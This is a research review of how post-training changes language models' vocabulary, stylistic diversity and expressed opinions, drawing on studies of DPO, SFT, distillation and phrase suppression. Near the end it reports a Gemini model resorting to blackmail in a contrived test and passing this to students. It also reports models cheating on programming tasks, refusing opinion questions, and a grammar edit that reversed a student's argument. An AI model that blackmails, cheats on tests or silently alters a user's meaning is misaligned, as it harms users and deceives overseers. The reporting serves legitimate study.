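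This mechanism could also explain why "nuanced" became so common even though readers seem to dislike it. A reward model could learn to favour the word if it appeared mostly in answers that raters preferred for other reasons. DPO can have the same effect without a reward model, for example when all the chosen answers come from a larger model, as they did for OLMo 3's reasoning model.

### Style copied from other models

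Chat models have recognisable styles. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell whether ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek had written a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time. Much of this accuracy came from differences in word frequencies, and the models remained recognisable after another model had rewritten or translated their text.

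*Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) found that a student model trained on a teacher model's answers reproduces the teacher's characteristic sequences of parts of speech, such as a determiner followed by an adjective and a noun. Shared word sequences identified the teacher less reliably.

These grammatical habits can survive much further training. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) replaced each word in a model's answers with a tag for its part of speech and counted sequences of three to five tags. They averaged these counts into a profile for each possible teacher, then looked for the teacher whose profile was unusually close to the student's answers. Because some profiles are close to almost everything, they also accounted for how far the possible teachers are from one another.

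They tested two small mathematics models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers and 12 models that various groups later built from those two. Ten of the 12 had further training that included no more of R1's answers. The method identified R1 as the teacher of all 12 on each of four sets of prompts, two mathematical and two conversational. It correctly found no sign of R1 in the two original base models. In models with public checkpoints, the teacher's grammar appeared during SFT and remained recognisable through preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

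The 12 models derive from only two parent models, so they are not 12 independent tests. The method identifies the closest teacher but doesn't measure how much of its style remains. But the comparison with the original base models is good evidence that the resemblance came from training on R1's answers.

The effects of preference tuning can build up when one model copies another, although copying itself doesn't amplify a habit. If preference tuning makes a word 2.6 times as common in a teacher, a student that imitates the teacher perfectly starts with that increase. Similar tuning of the student would then make the word about 6.8 times as common as it was originally. A researcher who compared the student's checkpoints would attribute the first increase to SFT, even though it came from the teacher's preference tuning. Jang and colleagues note that OLMo 2's developers used answers from GPT-4o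 for fine-tuning, so this could affect some of the models researchers use to compare training stages.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that both a reward and the reuse of model-written answers seem to have spread. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched.

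The "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest. Its instructions called for playful language, so some of this difference was to be expected. But when OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", the reward for the Nerdy style tended to be higher for answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. This is more direct evidence than the experiment with abstracts, because it comes from the reward that the company used in training.

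The company applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. This would happen if the reward's effect carried over in full, because the odds formula multiplies whatever rate a model starts with. For example, a tenfold increase could take mentions from one answer in 100 to one in ten with the instructions, and from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 without them.

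Some of the answers then ended up in later training data. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's SFT data, and that model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward makes the words more common and SFT on the resulting answers reinforces them. This is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't report the size of the reward gap or the results of training the same model without those examples, so it isn't clear how much each step contributed.

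## Can developers reduce the shift?

Developers can train a model to drop particular words and punctuation marks, and several recent commercial models have lost their best-known habits. It is harder to bring a model's whole vocabulary or range of subjects closer to that of human writing. In experiments, researchers have restored much of the variety in small models' stories and replaced a chat model's style with a novelist's, but each method reverses only part of the shift.

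### Fewer em dashes, other habits

The digital marketing agency Graphite compared the prose of successive commercial models in *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), for which nine models wrote articles on the same topics as 10,000 human articles from before ChatGPT. Graphite's October 2026 update added Claude Opus 5.5 and compared ten models with human writers on 9,974 matched topics. Every model received the same prompt, which didn't ask it to sound human or avoid known habits.

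Graphite calls a word, phrase or sentence pattern a "tell" if it is fairly frequent and at least twice as common in a model's articles as in the human ones. It also measures how much each model's word frequencies differ from human ones, and uses Claude Opus 5 to give a score from 0 to 100 for "mannered prose", meaning metaphor and flourish in place of direct statements. The table combines Graphite's figures with scores from Franzen (2026), *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*.

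| Measure | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Human articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from human word frequencies | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0.109 | – |
| Tells | 2,666 | 2,548 | about 3,700 | – |
| Mannered prose | 16.75 | 10.57 | 7.91 | 6.65 |

GPT-6 Astra would pass most informal tests for AI writing. It uses em dashes 88% less often than the human writers did, and a set of well-known AI words and phrases 29% less often. Yet its vocabulary diverges from the human writers' about twice as much as Claude Opus 5.5's does, and more than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the much older GPT-4.1. It has picked up other habits, and uses corrective phrases like "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often as people do. Only 45% of the tells that Druck found in Sol or Astra appear in both.

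Between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Claude's vocabulary moved towards human usage, but its use of em dashes moved away from it. Opus 5 used an em dash about every 340 words, roughly as often as the human writers, while Opus 5.5 uses one about every 67,000 words. The phrases that mark its text as machine-written also changed. "Is genuinely" is 26 times rarer in Opus 5.5 than in Opus 5, while "can help you" is eight times as common.

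Removing a model's well-known habits does little to restore the overall distribution, because the famous words make up so little of the text. Graphite's measure fell by 0.012 between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If that measure behaves like Jensen–Shannon divergence, a developer would have to correct about 500 words as overused as Llama's "nuanced" to produce the same fall.

The number of tells is harder to interpret. A phrase that falls from 20 times the human rate to three times still counts as a tell, so the total can stay almost constant even as the model uses these phrases less often. The human articles also come from many writers, and one person who wrote 10,000 articles would presumably have plenty of favourite phrases too.

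*The Economist* reached similar conclusions in a study quoted by Gruber (2026). The newspaper had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok write versions of its articles from summaries, then compared 1.2 million words of human and AI text. Only Claude used more em dashes than the human writers, and ChatGPT used fewer than the humans or any other model in the study. The models wrote longer sentences than people, with fewer commas and semicolons and hardly any parentheses, and their most overused word was "and".

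*The Economist* also compared the AI text with other newspapers and popular novels, to check that these differences weren't just quirks of its house style. The models also didn't quote experts, perhaps partly because they had only a summary to work from. Gude and colleagues found the same combination of long sentences and few quotations in their news texts.

Neither study includes base models, so neither can separate the effects of post-training from other changes between products. A new version may differ in its base model, pretraining data and post-training recipe. Druck told Franzen that developers probably target the best-known tells, but this is a guess.

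### Suppressing a list of phrases

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) tested how well developers can remove a model's writing habits. It first compared 2,000 pieces of creative writing by a model with human text to find the model's most overused words and phrases. The name "Elara" appeared about 85,500 times as often in Gemma 3 12B's writing as in the human text.

Their first tool works while the model writes. When a listed phrase appears, the program goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. The reduction is adjustable, so a model can generally avoid "tapestry" but still use it in an essay about weaving. In tests with up to 8,000 patterns, this removed every listed phrase without lowering the writing score. It also removed every "It's not X, it's Y" construction from a small Qwen model's output. However, the backtracking cut generation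 speed by 69% to 96%.

The second tool, final token preference optimization (FTPO), trains the model to use overused phrases less often. Each training example stops just before such a phrase would begin. The rejected token is the one that starts the phrase, and the chosen tokens are several plausible alternatives, such as "Nadia" and "Freya" instead of "Elara". Training raises the alternatives' scores above the rejected token's by a fixed margin and then stops adjusting them. A penalty keeps the scores of all other tokens close to their original values.

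Paech and colleagues compared FTPO with ordinary DPO on the same pairs. The table shows writing quality, which GPT-5 scored out of 100, and lexical diversity relative to the original Gemma model.

| Training | Phrases on list | Reduction in listed phrases | Writing quality | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
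| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

DPO harmed the writing so much partly because it has no such stopping point and keeps pushing the two tokens apart. With a β ten times as large, DPO did less harm but also removed fewer phrases. FTPO worked less well on Llama 3.3 70B, where it removed 66% of the listed phrases. To avoid repetitive text, the researchers trained only that model's output layer.

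FTPO removed about nine in ten listed phrases, but lexical diversity hardly changed. The method doesn't restore the base model's variety or return unlisted words to the frequencies found in human writing. The replacements also come from the model's other likely continuations, so one of them could become overused in turn, although training on several alternatives at once should make this less likely.

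### Protecting the choice of subject

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, tried to keep the base model's range of subjects while still teaching it to follow instructions. They treat writing as two steps. The model first settles on a meaning z, such as a topic, place and set of characters, and then puts it into words:

P(answer) = Σ R(z) × Q(answer | z), summed over all meanings z

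SFT normally changes both the choice of meaning (R) and the way of expressing it (Q). If half the stories in the SFT data are about a girl named Alice, the model learns both to write good stories and to write about Alice.

To separate the two, the researchers represented meaning as short text tags, such as "TOPIC: family relationships" or "LOCATION: Baghdad". Another language model wrote the tags, which were placed before each passage during pretraining. During SFT, each example contained a prompt, the tags for its answer and then the answer, but the tags didn't count toward the training objective. The model therefore learned how to write a story about Alice when the tags specified one, without learning to choose Alice more often. In use, the model writes its own tags and then an answer that matches them, and the user sees only the answer.

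The researchers trained three small models from scratch and measured the variety of their stories in eight respects, including genre, location and main character. The scores are average entropies, so a higher score means more variety. Ordinary SFT reduced variety, and the last column, calculated from these scores, shows how much of that loss the method prevented.

| Parameters | Base | Ordinary SFT | With protected tags | Share of loss avoided |
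|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

If these entropies are in bits, the 2.5-billion-parameter base model had about as much variety in each attribute as a random choice among 380 equally likely options. Ordinary SFT reduced that number to about 120, but with the tags it was about 315.

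This restored variety with little loss of accuracy. Average scores on nine knowledge and reasoning tests were within 1.4 points of those for ordinary SFT. At a given level of quality, as judged by a language model, the tagged models' stories were also more varied.

A second experiment gives good evidence that narrow training data causes the loss of variety. The researchers fine-tuned models on sets of about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, models trained on fewer topics wrote less varied stories. Narrowing the topics had much less effect on models with protected tags, and limiting the types of narrator instead barely changed them. Karouzos and colleagues had suspected the same cause in OLMo 3, but their datasets differed in several other ways.

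The main drawback is that developers have to add the tags during pretraining. When Springer and colleagues added them only at the SFT stage of the 1-billion-parameter model, its score rose from 6.64 to 7.06, well short of 7.67. Tagging the corpus took three days on a machine with eight processors, longer than the two days it took to pretrain the largest model. Tagging time would grow with the amount of text but not with the size of the model.

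It is also unclear whether the method works at the scale of commercial models. In the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, the researchers found that larger base models wrote more varied stories but larger chat models wrote less varied ones, so the loss of variety is greatest in models far bigger than any they trained. They also did not test whether the variety lasts through preference tuning, which reduced it further in OLMo 3's Instruct line.

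The method isn't designed to restore word choice. The tags mostly describe content, and the model still learns its phrasing from the SFT answers, so it could write about very different subjects and still use "tapestry" in every piece.

*CreativeInstruct* (2026) fine-tunes a chat model to switch at suitable points between a base model's freer writing and its own instruction-following. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) further pretrains a base model on creative writing, then uses reinforcement learning to encourage varied stories.

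### Rewarding unusual answers

Developers can also change which answers preference tuning favours. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, kept the DPO objective but selected the training pairs differently. In a common version of DPO, the model writes many answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the chosen and rejected answers. Diverse preference optimization (DivPO) instead chooses the most unusual of the high-scoring answers and rejects the most typical of the low-scoring ones.

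A setting called ρ determines how close an answer's score must be to the highest score for it to be chosen, or to the lowest for it to be rejected. If the scores run from 0.10 to 0.20 and ρ is 30%, the chosen answer must score at least 0.17 and the rejected one at most 0.13. At 0%, the method is the same as ordinary DPO. In one version, an answer counts as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, which directly opposes the effect of typicality bias.

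The researchers started from the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. In the first task, the model made up people, each with a first name, a birthplace and an occupation. The researchers generated 10,000 people per model and counted distinct values as a share of the valid answers. When training used new answers from the model at each step, this share averaged 8.5% after DPO and 54.1% after DivPO. The DivPO share was 45.6 percentage points higher, or more than six times as large, although the paper describes the difference as "45.6% more diverse".

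The gain for stories is much smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports a 74.6% increase in "story diversity" over DPO, with a 6.4% drop in quality, but this result comes from a task in which the model listed five keywords for a story title. To test whole stories, Lanchantin and colleagues gave the keywords to the original Llama model, which wrote a one-paragraph story from each list. The table shows how many different words appeared across 16 stories with the same title, and the stories' average reward-model score.

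| Source of keywords | Different words | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 766 | 0.161 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.164 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.160 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.153 |

At the 30% setting, DivPO's stories contained 15% more distinct words than DPO's and scored about 2% lower. At 50%, they contained 30% more and scored about 7% lower. The stories from the 30% version had only 6% more distinct words than the original chat model's. The study doesn't include the base model, so it can't show how much of the variety lost in earlier post-training DivPO recovers.

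*Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea but weights the training pairs instead of selecting them. As VentureBeat explains, the method calculates how much each answer differs from the others to the same prompt, then gives rare, high-quality answers more weight in DPO or a related method called ORPO. Suppose nine of ten good stories about a new king describe his nerves and the tenth is about a bear prince. In ordinary training, the nervous kings outweigh the bear prince 9 to 1. If the bear story counts five times as much as each of the others, the ratio falls to 9 to 5.

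According to The Decoder, the modified models' texts were 23% more diverse, but a quality score based on Reddit ratings fell by 5%. Given a prompt about a trembling new king, GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous rulers, while a modified Llama 3.1 8B also wrote about bear princes and set a story underwater.

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that rewards a set of answers for being both good and different in meaning. It measures the difference with the determinant of a table of similarities between the answers. For two answers with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. A model therefore can't earn this part of the reward by repeating its best answer.

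A model trained to score well on one measure of variety can still be monotonous in other ways. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, found that stories' emotional arcs and types of opening still became more uniform in models whose training was meant to preserve diversity.

### Training on an author's books

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) replaced the chat model's style instead of correcting it. The researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all from creative-writing master's programmes, to imitate passages by 50 well-known authors in 200 to 450 words. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same task and instructions, which included 20 sample passages and a detailed summary of the content.

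The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using that author's books. They divided the books into passages, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one, and trained the copy to reproduce the passage from its description. They left the passage that the model would later have to imitate out of the training data.

The expert writers judged pairs of human and AI passages without knowing which was which, and never judged their own work. A second group of judges were ordinary readers. The table shows how often a majority of judges preferred the AI passage.

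| Judges and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, writing quality | 17% | 62% |
| Experts, closeness to the author's style | 28% | 81% |
| Ordinary readers, writing quality | 56% | 69% |
| Ordinary readers, closeness to the author's style | 47% | 80% |

The two columns cover different sets of authors and models, so they aren't perfectly comparable. The experts' 62% also comes from only 90 pairs, so its 95% interval is roughly 52% to 72%. The change in the experts' judgements is still too large for chance to explain easily.

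Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, also ran AI detectors on the passages. One detector, Pangram, flagged 97% of the prompted models' passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model's passages also contained fewer clichés. Removing an internal direction lowered detection rates in many open models too, but the fine-tuning experiment showed that expert readers liked the result.

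Fine-tuning and generating text cost a median of $81 per author. At the quoted prices, that buys about three million tokens of training, a tiny fraction of what pretraining uses. Imitations weren't noticeably better for authors with more books. A chat model's usual style therefore seems fairly easy to override, even after extensive post-training.

Of the methods tested here, this one comes closest to restoring a human style, and it also raised judged quality. But each model learns only one author's style. The prompts fixed the content, so the results don't show whether a model's stories would vary in subject, and the passages were too short to show whether the quality would last through a plot.

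Fine-tuning can also create a legal risk. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 on authors' books and found that this can make models reproduce copyrighted books that they would normally refuse to reproduce. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found little overlap between their models' output and the original text, but they compared each output only with the passage it was meant to imitate. The later study searched the entire book, because models sometimes reproduce other parts.

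### No test of expressed values

None of these studies reports whether the values a model expresses changed along with its style. Paech and colleagues and Springer and colleagues tested knowledge, reasoning and writing. Lanchantin and colleagues measured variety and reward scores, and Chakrabarty and colleagues measured readers' preferences and detection rates. Lanchantin and colleagues cite earlier work by Wang and colleagues in which RLHF with the usual KL penalty left models expressing a limited range of political views, but they didn't test whether DivPO widens that range.

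FTPO would be the most useful starting point for such a test, because it changes individual word choices and leaves most of the model unchanged. Researchers could ask a model the same questions about values before and after removing 90% of the phrases it overuses. Fine-tuning on novels would be harder to interpret, since a model that learns an author's style may also learn the opinions in the novels.

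## Does preference tuning change values along with style?

Ordinary preference tuning seems to change a model's prose more than its opinions, because the two answers in a typical training pair differ in wording but rarely in the position they take. Supervised fine-tuning can change both, often within the first tenth of training. A model trained on another model's answers may pick up that model's reluctance to take sides as well as its phrasing. It is also debatable whether hedging and neutrality count as style.

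### Measuring a model's opinions

In an early study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys to language models and compared the answers with those of groups of Americans. The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. The answers from OpenAI's models tuned with human feedback were closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthier people. But the tuned models had been through several kinds of training, so the comparison can't show that preference tuning caused the difference.

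Bhatia and colleagues instead followed models through post-training. They define a model's expressed value on a topic as the average stance of its answers to questions that call for a judgement:

value(topic, stance) = average of p(stance | question, answer, topic)

The stance toward the topic is "support", "neutral" or "oppose", so a "Yes" to "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" counts as "oppose" for immigration. The average covers all the questions on the topic and several answers to each.

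The questions came from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries. GPT-4o rephrased these prompts as questions. The researchers then chose 11 topics on which people's values differ, such as abortion, the death penalty and climate action, and sampled 50 questions on each. Every model answered all 550 questions five times, in at most 256 tokens. For each answer, GPT-4o estimated the probability of each stance. When Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated this for 25,000 answers, it chose the same label 93% of the time.

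However, two models can agree on labels that don't fit a topic well. For questions about race, the classifier had to decide whether an answer supported or opposed "racism". In one experiment, training a model on answers written to oppose racism raised the share labelled "oppose" by 0.15 and the share labelled "support" by 0.18. GPT-4o may have labelled some answers as supporting racism when they only acknowledged it.

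The label "neutral" also covers very different answers, including a refusal to discuss abortion, a fair account of both sides and an answer that misses the point. More importantly, the stance a model writes when asked for its view doesn't show what it would do if it had to choose between two job applicants or divide a budget.

### Supervised fine-tuning changes stances early

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion) on two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5. Alpaca contains instructions and answers generated by an older OpenAI model. The table shows how SFT changed the probability of each stance in the smaller Llama model.

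| Topic | WildChat: neutral | Support | Oppose | Alpaca: neutral | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | +0.38 | −0.12 | −0.26 | +0.01 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Abortion | +0.73 | −0.30 | −0.43 | +0.10 | +0.15 | −0.25 |
| Economic and social policy | +0.66 | −0.38 | −0.28 | +0.14 | +0.03 | −0.17 |
| Climate action | +0.25 | −0.03 | −0.21 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.10 |

Averaged over all 11 topics, training on WildChat raised the model's share of neutral responses by 0.41, while training on Alpaca raised its share of supportive responses by 0.08.

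The immigration answers reached their new level of neutrality within the first 9% of training on WildChat. The change may have been faster, because the researchers saved the first checkpoint at about that point, after some 64,000 examples. Part of the change may come from the base model learning to answer questions at all, but that can't explain why the two datasets had such different effects, since both teach a model to answer.

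The direction of each change matches the training data. On these topics, 72% of WildChat conversations were neutral and 67% of Alpaca conversations were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral WildChat conversations and classified 62% as refusals and 38% as balanced discussions. GPT-3.5 often declined to answer such questions, and models trained on its conversations seem to have learned to do the same.

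Training on WildChat also made the answers more alike. On abortion, the share of answers in support fell by 30 percentage points and the share opposed fell by 43, so the base model must have taken a side at least 73% of the time. After training, most answers were neutral. Karouzos and colleagues found a steep loss of variety on contested questions in OLMo 3, and a move towards neutral answers could be one cause.

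### Why ordinary preference pairs teach little about values

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the fine-tuned models on about 61,000 pairs from each of two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning method for RLHF, with DPO and SimPO. SimPO is a simpler relative of DPO that has no reference model and requires the chosen answer to beat the rejected one by a fixed margin. They report that all three algorithms changed the models' stances little or not at all.

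They attribute this to how little the two answers in each pair disagree. They estimated each answer's stance and calculated the distance between the two. If one answer scores 0.8 for support and 0.2 for neutral, and the other scores 0.7 and 0.3, the distance is 0.14. If one answer is fully supportive and the other fully opposed, the distance is 1.41. Most pairs had a small distance, and their answers differed mainly in length, tone and writing style.

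The DPO objective shows why such pairs have little influence on stance. Treat an answer as a choice of stance followed by a choice of wording:

π(answer) = P(stance) × Q(wording | stance)

DPO uses the difference between the two answers' log probabilities, so if both take the same stance, log P(stance) cancels and the model can learn only from the wording. RLHF is similar, because a reward that depends only on wording doesn't favour one stance over another.

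However, this cancellation doesn't guarantee that stances stay fixed. A network uses the same parameters for wording and stance, so training one can affect the other. Pairs that differ in stance may also matter, even if they are rare. In Zhang, Xiong and colleagues' experiment with lists, about 100 consistent pairs were enough to give a reward model a strong bias.

At least one published result is also hard to call minimal. On ordinary preference data, SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27. On the same topic, the largest shift from SFT on WildChat was in the neutral share, which moved by 0.14 to 0.29 across the four models. In this case, preference tuning therefore affected climate answers about as much as SFT, the stage that supposedly fixed them.

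With only 50 questions per topic, a change of 0.05 could be due to chance, but a change of 0.27 is less likely to be. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that preference tuning on these datasets usually changes stances much less than SFT on WildChat does.

### Pairs that disagree

To test whether preference tuning can change stances at all, Bhatia and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. One version of the data always labelled the supporting answer as chosen, and the other reversed the labels. The table shows how much the favoured stance rose in the smaller Llama model after SFT on WildChat.

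| Topic | Favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

DPO can override what a model learned in SFT. On abortion, DPO made the same mostly neutral model almost entirely supportive or almost entirely opposed, depending on which answers were labeled "chosen".

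Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO amplifies stances the model already favours and moves it only partway towards others. The results for Qwen 3 4B fit this description. Averaged over the 11 topics, DPO raised support by 0.44 when the data favoured support, but raised opposition by only 0.23 when the data favoured opposition. In Llama, though, opposition rose slightly more than support (0.49 compared with 0.42).

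It is also unclear how much of the difference between algorithms comes from the algorithms themselves. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty and SimPO's to its margin. But, following common practice for each method, they used a learning rate 20 times as high for DPO as for PPO and SimPO. The learning rate controls the size of each update, so it could account for much of the difference.

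PPO's small effect also depended on the starting model. When training began from a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition by an average of 0.36 across topics, more than DPO did (0.27). The paper gives the same figures for Llama and Qwen, so at least one set is presumably a copying error.

The DPO objective implies that a smaller β lets a model move further from its reference model, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Bhatia and colleagues write the opposite and report an experiment that supports their claim. β also scales each DPO update, so a short run might not follow the trend at the optimum. But their remark describes the objective incorrectly and shouldn't be used as a guide to training. They describe the same penalty correctly when they discuss PPO.

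### Similar evidence from Gemini

A much larger test also points to SFT's importance. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Engels, Conmy and colleagues applied only the SFT part of Gemini's post-training to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. They then compared these models with the production versions, which had also been through reinforcement learning.

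The tests covered choices in ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and cheating on a programming task. The researchers also compared answers to 50,000 user prompts. The SFT-only models scored much like the production models throughout, which surprised the team. They caution that the result may not apply to other companies' models or to later versions of Gemini.

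This extends the finding from small open models to commercial ones, and from opinions to behaviour. But it doesn't show that reinforcement learning has no influence on values. If the SFT answers come from an earlier model that learned its behaviour through reinforcement learning, the new model can acquire that behaviour by imitation. In the same way, a word that preference tuning made common in a teacher model can reach its student through SFT.

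### The case that style and values are learned separately

In the simplest view, preference tuning teaches style, while values come from elsewhere. The best evidence for this is Bhatia and colleagues' analysis of preference pairs. If a dataset contains thousands of comparisons between a tidy answer and a rambling one that takes the same position on immigration, a model can learn to be tidy without changing its position. The superficial alignment hypothesis is related, but it contrasts style with knowledge, not with values.

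The experiment with disagreeing pairs also supports this view. Qwen2.5-72B wrote both the supporting and the opposing answers, so two models trained on opposite labels learned opposite opinions from text by the same model. The two presumably write in a similar style, though nobody measured this. If they do, opinions can change almost completely while style stays the same.

This view fits ordinary preference tuning better than SFT. An SFT example has no rejected answer to cancel out any part of the target answer, so the model learns to reproduce all of it, including its vocabulary, its length and the position it takes.

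### The case that they share causes

On another view, a model's style and values change together because they come from the same people and models. For example, GPT-3.5 wrote all the answers in WildChat, so a model trained on them learns from GPT-3.5 both how to phrase an explanation and when to refuse to give an opinion. Raters could also influence both style and values. Santurkar and colleagues noted that the tuned models reflected the opinions of groups that resembled the raters OpenAI had described. The theory that "delve" came from African raters is a similar argument about vocabulary, but the evidence for it is weaker.

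The best experimental evidence about teachers comes from a follow-up post, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT data, varying only which model wrote the answers.

The researchers looked for three traits found in Gemini's own SFT model. That model often resorted to blackmail in a contrived test, sometimes doubted that the year was 2026, and expressed negative emotion when repeatedly told that it was wrong. Blackmail and confusion about the date persisted when the training used answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when it used OLMo's original answers. Student models also tended to score higher when their teachers did.

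About 5% of the prompts involved role-play, and using Gemini's answers for only those prompts was enough to produce the blackmail. Replacing only those answers was enough to remove it. Deleting those prompts instead made almost no difference, perhaps because milder versions of the behaviour remained in other answers.

The researchers suspect that Gemini blackmails in this test because it tends to role-play. If so, a habit that looks like a matter of genre can affect what a model does. But the results don't suggest that a student copies all of its teacher's traits together. Negative emotion depended on the prompts and hardly at all on the teacher, and the strength of the other traits didn't simply match the teacher's. So a student may write like its teacher but differ from it on a particular value.

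Juzek and Ward go beyond the idea of shared causes and treat word overuse itself as a form of misalignment. They define a model as misaligned with a group when its output doesn't match that group's opinions, values or expectations. By this definition, a model could be well aligned with the people who rate its answers but poorly aligned with the people who use it. This could happen even when training works as designed, for example if raters like "nuanced" and users find it irritating.

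The same gap could occur with opinions, so overused words are a possible warning sign. The evidence for the gap is still weak, because Juzek and Ward's raters showed at most a slight preference for the suspect words, and the experiment had no separate group of users to compare them with. A mismatch in vocabulary also doesn't establish a mismatch in opinions, since people who write differently can hold the same views.

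### The case that some style choices are value choices

Style and values can't be separated for some features. Choosing between "crucial" and "important" is a matter of style, because the two words express much the same judgement. Choosing between "racism is wrong" and "there are many perspectives on racism" changes the judgement as well. A developer who trains a model to sound balanced on every subject has therefore decided, perhaps without intending to, that it should treat every question as open.

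The effect of training on WildChat is hard to classify because a single change affected both style and values. The model learned to write "there are strong arguments on both sides", a stock phrase that would show up in a word count. The phrase also expresses the neutral stance that Bhatia and colleagues count as a value.

Hedging can distort the measurement too. Suppose a model always opposes the death penalty, and the classifier gives its plain answers a 0.95 probability of "oppose". After training, the model reaches the same conclusion but begins with two paragraphs on the other side's arguments, and the probability falls to 0.6. This would look like a large drift in values, but the drift is real only if giving the other side more space counts as a change of position.

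The loss of anger and conflict that Li and colleagues found in OLMo's stories may reflect a judgement about which feelings are suitable for a reader, or it may only be a writing habit. Either way, a story about an eviction presents it differently if nobody gets angry.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* shows how this can matter to people who use the models to help them write. In one experiment, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them had access to GPT-4o mini. Neutral essays were nearly 70% more common among people who relied on it heavily (a relative increase, for example from 30% of essays to 51%).

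The researchers assigned access at random, but participants decided how much to use the model, and only 27 used it extensively. The result is consistent with models steering people towards neutrality, but people who had no strong opinion to begin with might also have been more willing to let a model write the essay.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, asked three models to revise them using a human expert's comments, and compared each revision with the student's own. The models' revisions moved further from the originals than the students' did, and in a more uniform direction, even when the models were told to correct only the grammar.

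In one case, a student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars didn't outweigh the drawbacks and that "perhaps" America wasn't ready for them. Claude Haiku's grammar correction swapped the advantages and drawbacks in that comparison, which reversed the student's reasoning. It also removed "perhaps" and added that America would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently. Other edits made essays more neutral or more favourable to the technology.

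These examples show that an edit presented as stylistic can change an argument, but not how often this happens. The study measured overall change by the distance between embeddings, which new wording can also affect, so a large distance doesn't prove that the conclusion changed. The edits also roughly doubled both positive and negative emotional language, the opposite of the flattening in OLMo's stories. The study didn't include base models, so its results can't show whether any of these tendencies came from post-training.

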